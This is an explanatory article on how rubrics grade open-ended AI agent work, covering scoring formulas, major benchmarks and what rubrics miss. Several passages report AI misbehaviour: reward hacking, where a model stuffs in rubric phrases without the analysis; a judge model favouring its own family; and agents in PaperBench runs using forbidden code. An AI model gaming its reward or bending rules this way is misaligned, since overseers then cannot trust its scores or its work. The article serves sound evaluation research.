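# Rubric-based grading of open-ended AI agent work and what it misses

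## What a rubric is and how it becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and produces a result at the end. For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by testing whether code gives the right number. But much of what people now ask agents to produce, such as a market report, a financial model in a spreadsheet or a reply to a patient's question, has no single right answer, and two good versions may have hardly a sentence or a formula in common.

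Rubric-based grading is a common way to score open-ended work by AI agents. Someone writes a rubric, which is a list of what a good result should contain and what it should avoid. A person or a second language model then marks each item as met or not met, and a fixed formula turns the marks into a score. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues recount in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). AI developers use the scores to compare systems and to train them.

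### Why open-ended work is hard to grade

Grading is difficult partly because a result can fall short in so many ways. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the work of junior investment bankers and wrote that a spreadsheet or slide deck can be "suboptimal in countless ways". When they had bankers critique the same files freely, different bankers picked out very different flaws. The standards also depend on the purpose of the work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses research reports as its example. A market scan and the due diligence for an acquisition call for different standards, experts may disagree on whether a report is comprehensive, and the correct answer changes as the sources change.

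Automatic tests get around the disagreement by asking a narrower question. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of issues from open-source software projects, works this way: the agent writes a code change, and the change passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Such tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they cover only what somebody thought to program. The evaluation group METR measured the gap in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have turned away roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for the maintainers' own inconsistency. (The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after comments.)

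Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the task description omits, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Tests are even more limited outside software. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office workflows, notes that deterministic checks alone cannot establish whether a report addresses its audience or a workbook offers a useful analysis.

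The opposite approach is whole-work review, in which an expert judges the overall quality of the work without a rubric. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used it for tasks from 44 occupations, with professionals ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables for the same request. A reviewer can object to anything, including faults that nobody foresaw. But each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed only 71% of the time. The judgments of METR's maintainers also varied. METR had mixed 47 human-written code changes in with the agents' changes, and the maintainers accepted about 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all 47 before the study.

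A rubric keeps some of the breadth of an expert's view but breaks it into questions small enough to answer quickly and more or less consistently. It also makes particular failures visible. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) supports itemized grading partly because a single overall score for a long report easily hides a critical error. In *PaperBench*, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) kept splitting each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check it in under 15 minutes. Grading a whole attempt still took human experts tens of hours, so they had a language model do the grading. The drawback of a rubric is that its writer has to decide in advance what will count.

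### The vocabulary

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with weights, for grading one piece of work. The work either meets or does not meet each *criterion*. For example, a criterion in one of Lau and colleagues' banking rubrics requires certain earnings-per-share figures to be within five cents of stated values. A *weight*, or number of points, shows how much a criterion matters. The bankers used 1 for "nice to have", 3 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical.

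Chen and colleagues distinguish between holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement; analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately; and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition. Agent benchmarks rely heavily on atomic rubrics, though some use graded levels (*DuMateBench* has five, from 0 to 4).

A *presence criterion* gives credit when the work contains something, such as a cost estimate. An *absence criterion* checks that the work does not contain something wrong or unwanted. Rubric writers can phrase an absence criterion as "the report cites no invented source", which earns points when true, or as "the report cites an invented source", which loses points when true. An *unlisted error* is a flaw in the work that no criterion mentions.

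The *deliverable* is what the agent hands in, such as a report, a code repository or a set of spreadsheets. The *trajectory* is the record of how the agent produced it, including its messages, tool calls and the results of those calls. The trajectory can differ from the actual outcome. In Anthropic's example, the agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the grader needs to check whether the airline's database contains a reservation. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that a grader must also examine changes to the agent's surroundings, such as an email it has sent.

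The *judge* is whoever marks the criteria, and a *model judge* is a language model doing this job. A judge gives a *false pass* by marking a criterion as met when it is not, and a *false fail* is the reverse. These terms describe the mark, not its effect on the score. For example, the criterion "the report cites an invented source" subtracts points when met. If the judge overlooks an invented source, the criterion gets a false fail, and the score comes out too high.

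### The points rule

Suppose a city asks an agent for a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and a transport planner has written this rubric (the example is invented):

| Criterion | Points | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a ten-year cost within 5% of the planner's figure | 10 | yes |
| Compares at least two charging schemes | 7 | yes |
| Discusses the loss of range in winter | 5 | no |
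| Opens with a one-page summary | 3 | no |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −8 | no |

Under the points rule, the score is the sum of the points of all criteria that hold, negative points included, divided by the sum of all positive points:

score = (points of the criteria that hold) ÷ (all positive points)

The positive points add up to 25. The report meets the first two criteria and has no invented source, so it gets (10 + 7) ÷ 25 = 17/25, or 68%. With an invented source, it would get (10 + 7 − 8) ÷ 25 = 9/25, or 36%. The negative criterion changes only the numerator, so a report that meets every positive criterion and commits no listed fault still scores 100%. Mistakes by the judge directly change the score. For example, a false pass on winter range alone would raise the report's score from 68% to 88%.

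HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses this rule with points between −10 and 10. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is limited to the range 0 to 1. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for rubric grading, instead limits each individual score to that range. The difference can be large. A bus report that meets none of the positive criteria and invents a source scores −8/25, or −32%. Averaged with the 68% report, it gives 18% under HealthBench's method and 34% under Autorubric's, which raises the negative score to zero first.

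All versions of the rule assume that each criterion contributes to the total independently of the rest, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) spells out. The summary page is worth 3 points whether the cost figure behind it is right or wrong.

### The tree rule

Long rubrics often have a hierarchy. PaperBench arranges its criteria as a tree, with the overall goal at the root, the main parts of the work below it, and single yes-or-no criteria at the leaves. Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Every other node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, calculated upwards from the leaves to the root.

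Take a root with two children, "the code works" with weight 3 and "the write-up is complete" with weight 1. The code branch has two equally weighted leaves, of which the agent meets one, so the branch scores 0.5. The write-up branch has one leaf, which the agent meets, so it scores 1. The root then gets

(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625.

A weight in a tree expresses a node's importance relative to its siblings, the other nodes under the same parent. Starace and colleagues add that a weight does not necessarily reflect how hard an item is to implement. A leaf's influence on the final score depends on every weight along the path to the root. In this example, each code leaf accounts for half of three quarters, or 37.5%, of the total. If all the leaves hang directly from the root, the tree rule reduces to the weighted percentage of criteria met. Lau and colleagues use that formula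 for the banking tasks, and the points rule gives the same number whenever a rubric has no negative points.

Some benchmarks require a submission to pass certain checks before it can earn any points. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out physics research projects and submit numerical results and a manuscript. A program checks the numbers, and a model judge applies a rubric in which the physicist who wrote the task has marked some criteria as "blockers". If the numbers are wrong or any blocker fails, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted percentage based on the remaining criteria, each graded 0, 1 or 2. A well-written paper with a wrong result therefore gets zero, whereas under the plain points or tree rule it would keep the credit for its writing.

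### Measuring a system and training it

The same score can be used to measure a model's performance or to train it. Dücker and colleagues note that agent environments now commonly do both, using the benchmark grade as the signal for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely and attempts like the low-reward ones less likely.

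With a rubric, the reward is the rubric score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as a weighted sum of the marks on the individual criteria, from which training typically subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This lets developers train on tasks that have no automatic test, but adding the marks into one number loses most of the rubric's detail. A bus report that meets all four positive criteria but cites an invented source scores (25 − 8) ÷ 25, or 68%, the same as the honest but incomplete report in the table. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that the training algorithm treats attempts with equal totals as equally good.

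A moderately faulty score may be good enough for measurement. If a judge is equally generous to every system, the ranking stays the same, and random mistakes tend to average out over many tasks. But mistakes that favour one system can distort the ranking. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade some of the physics work, it was more lenient towards models of its own family.

Grading errors matter more in training than in a comparison of existing systems, because the model changes in response to the score. Suppose the judge gives the 5 points for winter range to any report that contains the words "winter range". In a comparison, this might add a few points to some reports. Over thousands of training attempts, a model can learn to insert the phrase every time and drop the analysis. This is called *reward hacking*, where the score used in training rises while the quality it is meant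 to measure stagnates or falls. Detecting it requires a separate assessment that was not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such check, in which a panel of three stronger models regrades the same answers and a criterion counts as met only if all three agree. The panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so a gap between the two scores reveals grading errors but not problems that the rubric never mentions.

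So what does a score of 68% say about the bus report? That depends on the answers to four questions, which call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Are the marks right? Somebody has to compare the judge's marks with those of experts, or plant known errors in the work and see whether the judge finds them.
2. Is the list complete? The report might recommend chargers that do not fit the city's buses. If no criterion covers this, a perfect judge will still return 68%.
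3. Does length pay? A longer report has more chances to touch on winter range or a second charging scheme, and the extra pages cost nothing unless a criterion penalizes them. Some benchmarks therefore publish a *length-adjusted score*, which a fixed formula lowers for long answers and raises for short ones.
4. Can the agent aim at the list? Developers usually hide the rubric, as Starace and colleagues did to keep agents from fitting their work to the criteria. But anyone could guess that a report on buses will earn points for a cost estimate, and a model that has trained on thousands of rubrics may guess a good deal more.

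## How the main rubric-graded benchmarks are built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. Most of the published evidence on rubric grading comes from a handful of benchmarks whose designs differ widely. Their rubrics have anywhere from one criterion to nearly two thousand, and the people who wrote the criteria include scientists whose own papers the agents have to replicate and bankers filling in templates. The same score, such as 60%, therefore means something different in each benchmark.

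### PaperBench

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025 to measure whether agents can replicate machine-learning research. Starace and colleagues picked 20 papers that had earned a talk or a "spotlight" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets the paper, some clarifications from its authors and instructions, and must write all the code from scratch. It may browse the web but may not use the authors' code or other people's replications. Ten of 646 runs broke that rule and received a score of zero.

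The agent can't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what needs replicating. It submits a code repository with one script that is supposed to run everything. The benchmark's software then copies the repository to a fresh machine and runs the script there. This helps to distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote in by hand. The rerun may take up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few of them contained anything like the papers' full experiments.

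Each leaf of a PaperBench rubric is one of three types of criterion. A code criterion requires source code that appears to implement some component correctly. An execution criterion requires a particular computation to have run on the fresh machine, and a result criterion requires the output to agree with a finding of the paper. For example, one of the 20 papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. Its criteria include writing the code that generates predictions on a certain dataset, running a simplified version of the forecasting method in every configuration, and finding that the simplified version scores worse.

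Result criteria alone would be enough in principle, since replication means matching the results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 are about code, 4,076 about execution and only 566, or 7%, about results. Because the leaves are weighted, the results' share of the score can differ from 7%. The rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves, but every paper counts equally in the average.

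Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of the project. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and then one of the paper's authors checked it under a formal agreement. Each paper took weeks and many tens of hours of labour. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. It also tried using language models to write the rubrics, but even o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, struggled to produce a reliable one from start to finish. Starace and colleagues concede that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid, so a PaperBench score depends on one careful judgement of what matters in a paper.

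The best agent in the main 2025 experiment ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. The o1 agent scored 13.2%, but 24.4% with different software that kept it from stopping early and prompted it to work in small steps. Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning also tried some of the papers. On three of those papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. Taking the best of three attempts raises the human score somewhat, and the participants could use AI assistants.

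Published scores have risen since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.73% for AiScientist, a system of several agents that pass on their notes and results through shared files. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 29.45% in the same tests. In November 2026, *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues) reported 29.87% for a cheaper system, still below AiScientist's 33.73% in its comparison.

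It is hard to tell how much progress this represents, because the AiScientist tests gave agents 24 hours instead of 12 and replaced o3-mini, the judge in the 2025 experiments, with GPT-5.4. With the plain agent software of 2025, the newer model GLM-5 scored 22.58%, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. GLM-5 may be little better at this kind of work, or GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge. The published scores are not enough to tell which, and they provide little evidence about models later than GPT-5.5.

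*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, gives agents 93 replication tasks from 12 research areas. The best of ten agent configurations earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. Agents often built plausible models and ran the right kind of simulation, but did poorly at validating the outcome.

### HealthBench and other medical rubrics

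HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, grades answers more than agent work. A model reads a conversation about health and writes the next reply. The benchmark matters here because most experiments on rubric grading use it.

HealthBench's 5,000 conversations are artificial. Some came from language models and others from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The 262 physicians who worked on the benchmark had practised in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria, and there are 48,562 distinct criteria in total. A criterion might be, for example, a fact to include or technical jargon to avoid, as HTN reported in *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

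GPT-4.1 grades the answers in OpenAI's medical benchmark and was also one of the models tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 both outscored answers written by physicians. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a score of 0.61 for o3 on a sample of the questions, in line with OpenAI's own result.

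HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It draws on real chats between clinicians and models, and at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review, according to the slides in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Its rubrics are far shorter, averaging 2.16 criteria per question in the sample that Farrow and colleagues used. If a question has two equally weighted criteria, one wrong mark changes its score by half the available points.

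Alibaba's ClinConsensus instead fixed the number of criteria at exactly 30 for each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a pilot, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones included minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. All criteria have equal weight, so credit for communication can offset a medication error. The team acknowledges that equal weights do not capture an error's severity.

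The same team also had physicians write answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, they met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or about 34%. The 11 language models in the main test, graded by GPT-5.1, scored between 39.6% and 52.1%. Because the judges differed, the scores are only loosely comparable, and they don't establish that all 11 models are better doctors. A rubric with 30 equally weighted items gives the highest scores to the answers that cover the most items, and a physician answering a question has little reason to cover everything a panel can think of.

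### Rubrics for bankers, consultants and lawyers

BankerToolBench, from Handshake AI, has 100 investment banking tasks. A task takes a banker five hours on average and up to 21. The agent receives a request much like one from a senior banker, along with background documents, market data and company filings. Because agents know little of the trade's unwritten rules, the request also has a section explaining some conventions, such as which data source to use for each purpose. The agent is not supposed to use the internet.

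Lau and colleagues had the banker who wrote each task do the work first, then look at what an AI agent had produced from the same request, and write the rubric using both. The criteria therefore reflect mistakes that agents really make. They probably also suit the agents of early 2026 best, since a later model may fail in ways the bankers had not seen.

The bankers needed help writing the rubrics. Committees struggled to agree, and the rubrics for similar tasks "varied haphazardly", so Handshake AI gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, target weights for each category of criteria, and templates that needed only a key value filled in. The categories cover technical correctness, presentation, following instructions, transparency, consistency between files, and risk disclosure. At least four bankers worked on every task, and either of two final reviewers could send it back.

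The first version had 150 criteria per task on average. In a sample of 24 tasks from version 1.1, Dücker and colleagues counted between 67 and 128 criteria per task, with a median of 104. A model judge with access to the files marks each criterion.

When the benchmark was released in April 2026, the best of nine models, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half the criteria. Only 2% of its deliverables met every criterion weighted "critical". Bankers who rated the models' files without the rubric found none that they would send to a superior without edits.

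APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor released in January 2026, has much shorter lists. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of professionals work on invented projects for five to ten days. They played partners, analysts or customers, wrote emails and produced spreadsheets and slides. This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Investment bankers, consultants and lawyers then wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to use the files and applications in its workplace. A typical task takes an expert one to two hours.

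Each task has one to ten criteria, with a mean of 4.06. Every criterion is essential, and an attempt passes only if it meets them all. The best model at release, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. It met 39.5% of the criteria on average, which would have been its main reported score under the usual weighted percentage. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge.

Such short lists work because most of the tasks ask for something narrow. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to send a message, such as one stating a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The number may depend on a long chain of steps, but one criterion can check it. Lau and colleagues showed APEX-Agents and GDPval to their bankers, who objected that the rubrics were incomplete and could give high scores to unusable work. Lau and colleagues were launching a competing benchmark, but the objection has some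 merit for the 58 APEX-Agents tasks that require a file, because four criteria can cover only a small part of what may go wrong in a slide deck.

Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks to complete 96 of them from scratch, to check whether the tasks were possible and the rubrics fair. The experts found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of cases, and the team then fixed these problems across the benchmark.

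### ResearchRubrics

"Deep research" agents search the web and write long reports with citations. To test them, Scale AI built a set of 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each prompt (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RESEARCHRUBRICS*). Ideas for the prompts came from forums and question-and-answer sites, so the topics range from consumer advice to history and technical documentation. One person proposed a prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed and revised them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they had a strong scientific or technical background and were familiar with the area, though they did not have to specialize in it.

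Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 means the report is fundamentally flawed without the item, and a weight of −4 or −5 marks an error serious enough to make the report harmful or invalid. Weights closer to zero are for refinements and lesser faults. Many criteria cover things the prompt doesn't mention but an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment the user wants explained.

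The judge can also mark a criterion as partially satisfied, which earns half of its points. Without this partial credit, Google's Gemini Deep Research, which scored highest at release, would have dropped from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's system from 66.4% to 59.7%, and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. Their order would have stayed the same. Partial credit also lowered agreement between model judges and people by about 20 points on the paper's measure.

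### GDPval and grading by comparison

In GDPval's main grading, professionals rank unlabelled deliverables without scoring them against criteria. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. A model's score is the share of its deliverables that experts judge at least as good as a human professional's. When GDPval was released in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%.

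That number is easier to interpret than a rubric percentage, because it measures a model's work against what a person in the job produced. It also has no natural ceiling, because Patwardhan and colleagues can replace the human deliverables with stronger ones once models beat them. But every new model needs a new round of expert judgments. In the published experiments, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at over an hour each. Writing a rubric also takes a lot of expert time, but only once, and a model judge can then apply it to any number of agents.

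Users of GDPval have looked for ways to avoid the expense. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) kept the blind comparison but had a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, choose between the deliverables. GDPval's published tasks also have rubrics, although its main score doesn't use them. The systems under test received each task and its files but not its rubric.

### The choices compared

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per task | Who wrote the criteria | Headline score |
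|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 20 | 69 to 1,963 | engineers with an author of each paper | weighted tree |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | median 11 | physicians | points rule |
| BankerToolBench | 100 | 150 on average, later about 100 | bankers, with model drafts and templates | weighted share of criteria met |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 1 to 10 | bankers, consultants and lawyers | share of attempts that meet every criterion |
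| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 20 to 43 | people with a technical background | points rule with half marks |
| GDPval | 1,320 | none in the main score | no one | share of wins and ties against a professional |

All the rubrics in the table are nominally task-specific, but many criteria are shared between tasks. BankerToolBench reuses templates for tasks of the same kind, and only about 42% of the criteria in ClinConsensus are unique to one case, with some of the others appearing in a great many. Shared criteria take less work to write and make scores more comparable between tasks, but they cannot include the facts of a particular case. A judge given the criterion "The answer is accurate" has to find out what is accurate, but if the criterion states the right dose, the judge only has to look for that dose in the answer.

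Designers disagree most about whether to let language models write criteria. Sharma and colleagues banned it, arguing that people who merely review a model's draft tend to stay close to it. When they had a model rewrite finished criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement between the model judge and human graders on reports by Gemini Deep Research dropped from 0.76 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But short examples in the original rubrics raised agreement slightly. BankerToolBench's rubrics, by contrast, became consistent only after a model supplied the drafts.

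The two findings are compatible. In the Scale AI experiment, the model produced the final wording and may have shifted the meaning of criteria that were already clear, whereas at Handshake AI, bankers decided the final wording and used the drafts to standardize their work. Bankers who start from a draft may still overlook faults they would have listed on a blank page. This risk worries Sharma and colleagues, but no one has published a test of it in these benchmarks.

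Good rubrics take many hours of human work. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt and roughly one per criterion. BankerToolBench took over 5,700 hours, or 57 per task, although that includes doing the tasks, reviewing them and grading deliverables. This workload helps explain why the benchmarks with the longest rubrics have so few tasks. It also gives developers a reason to reuse a rubric for years, and for training as well as measurement.

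Handshake AI, Mercor and Scale AI all published their rubrics so that others could check and apply them, but this also lets developers see the rubrics even if their agents can't see them during a task. Handshake AI and Mercor keep agents off the web during a task, but a deep-research agent needs the web and might find the rubric for its report there. The rubrics may also be in later models' training data. Starace and colleagues raise the same concern about the original code for the 20 papers they use, nearly all of which is online, and they keep a further set of papers for internal use.

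## What the scoring arithmetic rewards and ignores

Even if the judge marks every criterion in the bus rubric correctly, the score can still be misleading, because the formula uses only the marks. Many of the consequences can be worked out on paper before any agent attempts a task.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

The bus report earned 17 of 25 points, or 68%. Suppose it had also said that the depot's existing power supply can charge the whole fleet overnight, when in fact it can charge only a tenth of the fleet. A city that believed this would buy buses it could not run. The score would still be 68%, because the cost figure would still be within 5%, the report would still compare two charging schemes, and the other three marks would not change either. A different formula would not help, since any formula that uses only the marks gives the same score to two reports with identical marks.

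Farrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with two medical answers that get practically the same score from the same rubric and judge, though one is safe and the other recommends a hundred times the right dose. Their experiments with planted errors produced many such ties.

Some errors do lower the score. If the report gives the wrong ten-year cost, the first criterion fails and the score drops to 7/25, or 28%. A criterion that includes the correct figure therefore penalizes any wrong figure given in its place, but not false claims elsewhere in the report.

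A criterion that requires the right figure may not catch a wrong one that appears alongside it. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 11 professional projects in which new information kept arriving. In one project, a client corrected a planned payment from 48.4 million to 42.5 million yuan. An agent running on the model GLM 5.2 entered the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. This work would still meet a criterion that only requires the corrected amount to appear in the workbook.

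### How criteria make up for one another

Suppose the city council will decide mainly on the ten-year cost. One report gets the cost wrong but meets the other three positive criteria, so it scores (7 + 5 + 3) ÷ 25, or 60%. Another gets the cost right and opens with a summary, but leaves out the charging schemes and winter range, so it scores (10 + 3) ÷ 25, or 52%. A council given the higher-scoring report would base its decision on the wrong cost.

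Decision theorists call such a rule compensatory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another under this kind of rule, whereas under a non-compensatory rule a poor result on a critical criterion limits the overall score. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a plain or weighted sum was still the default way to combine criteria in November 2026.

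Raising the cost figure's weight from 10 points to 13 would fix this particular case, because the report with the right cost would then score higher, 16/28 to 15/28. But to guarantee that a report with the right cost always beats one with the wrong cost, the figure would have to outweigh all the other criteria combined, and few rubrics come close to that. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria. The heaviest, the accuracy of the final calculation, carries 10.36% of the weight when all the criteria apply, so a workbook with the wrong final answer could still score almost 90%.

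*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this effect by the share of the score that an answer can keep when it fails just one criterion that a panel considers essential and meets all the others. The average across 60 expert-written rubrics was 95%, and a 5% loss is small for missing something essential. That figure is for the essential criterion whose failure lowers the score least in each rubric, so missing others may lower it more. The panel was a language model playing five expert roles.

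A summed score also doesn't reflect how hard each criterion is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a medical answer that earns as much for a reminder to drink water as for judging correctly how urgently the patient needs care. To test what raises or lowers such a reward, the study edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had a model judge grade them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. These last two changes are no larger than the effect of rewording an answer without changing its meaning, about one point. The needless test didn't lower the reward because no criterion forbade it. The gain from naming items may be partly due to a lenient judge.

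### Why most criteria ask for something to be there

Adding text to a report can turn a presence criterion from "not met" to "met", but it can rarely do the reverse. Once a report compares two charging schemes, another ten pages will not undo the comparison. Style criteria are an exception, since extra pages can make a clear report confusing. Only an absence criterion penalizes adding the wrong thing. In the bus rubric, adding a section on winter range and a summary page would earn 8 points, and the only way to lose points by writing more is to cite an invented source.

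Real rubrics are similarly lopsided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, a collection of machine-generated rubrics. They did the same for HealthBench. The table shows each type's share of the total weight.

| What the criterion checks | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
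| States a specific fact or piece of advice | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

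The remaining 1% or so fits neither group. The language model that sorted the criteria must have made some mistakes, but the imbalance is too large for them to explain. That 90% of the weight still covers some accuracy, since a criterion that demands a specific fact also checks that fact, but the accuracy of everything else in the answer gets little weight. Another set of rubrics shows a similar imbalance. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), 415 of 3,934 criteria, or 11%, subtract points.

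Agents are better at covering a subject than at getting it right. All seven systems that Liu and colleagues tested scored highest on completeness, averaging 75.8 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for correctness and 54.4 for usability. So a rubric that mostly rewards coverage will probably make the same work look better than one that gives more weight to correctness.

The imbalance is hard to avoid. A request largely determines what a good answer must contain, so a transport planner can make a reasonably complete list of what to cover, such as the cost, the charging schemes and the winter range. The planner can't list every possible error, because there are countless false statements for every true one, and an agent may make one about something the planner never expected the report to discuss. For example, one HealthBench criterion penalizes answers that list a hormonal contraceptive among the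 non-hormonal ones, a mistake that would be hard to think of without having seen an answer that makes it. Reports can also be rambling or overconfident without containing a false sentence.

A rubric can catch errors that nobody predicted when the agent works in a closed environment. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in simulated companies and has them do office work according to a long handbook. Of its 824 criteria, 28.2% check that the agent did nothing wrong. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events. A program then checks that the calendar has exactly 286 events and that the mailbox still has its original seven messages. If the agent has created an extra event, the check fails. This works because the developers know the complete starting state and can forbid everything outside the task. A report can't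 be checked this way because nobody can specify in advance how many statements a good one should make.

### Penalties and broad criteria

After seeing the false claim about the depot, the planner could add a penalty of −8 points for "misstates how many buses the depot can charge", which would lower the report's score to 36%. But the penalty would cover only this mistake, and because the rubric adds up points, the agent could make up for it elsewhere. A section on winter range and a summary page are together worth 8 points, enough to bring the score back to 68%.

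Penalties for general types of error cover more mistakes than penalties for specific errors. Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each of 13 types of medical error, such as a wrong dose or fabricated evidence. The criteria helped the judge find several of these types, but it also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

Penalties also make scores harder to compare because they can be counted in two ways. Under HealthBench's rule, an answer earns nothing for avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for every fault avoided and include the penalties in the denominator. This raises the bus report's score from 68% to (17 + 8)/33, or 76%, and gives a blank page 8/33, or 24%. When they scored the same HealthBench answers both ways, the average was 0.212 under the original rule and 0.474 under theirs.

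The planner could also add a broad criterion, such as "contains no factual errors", which would cover the depot and everything else in the report. If the judge had every relevant fact about buses and the city, this criterion would catch any unlisted error that is a false statement. But the rubric would then contribute very little, because the judge would have to decide which claims to check and find out whether they are true, much as an expert would when reviewing the work without a rubric.

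Broad criteria make the score depend on the judge. Farrow and colleagues had three language models grade pairs of sound and faulty answers. With a generic rubric, the models differed considerably in how well their scores separated the two, and the differences shrank as the rubrics became more specific. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of model judges on instruction-following tasks, also found that most judges did poorly on criteria about general quality or task completion, which have no clear-cut condition to check.

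A broad criterion also can't reflect how serious an error is, because it yields only one mark. A wrong date in a footnote and the false claim about the depot both violate "contains no factual errors". A strict judge would fail almost any long report, while a more forgiving judge would have to decide which errors matter without guidance from the rubric.

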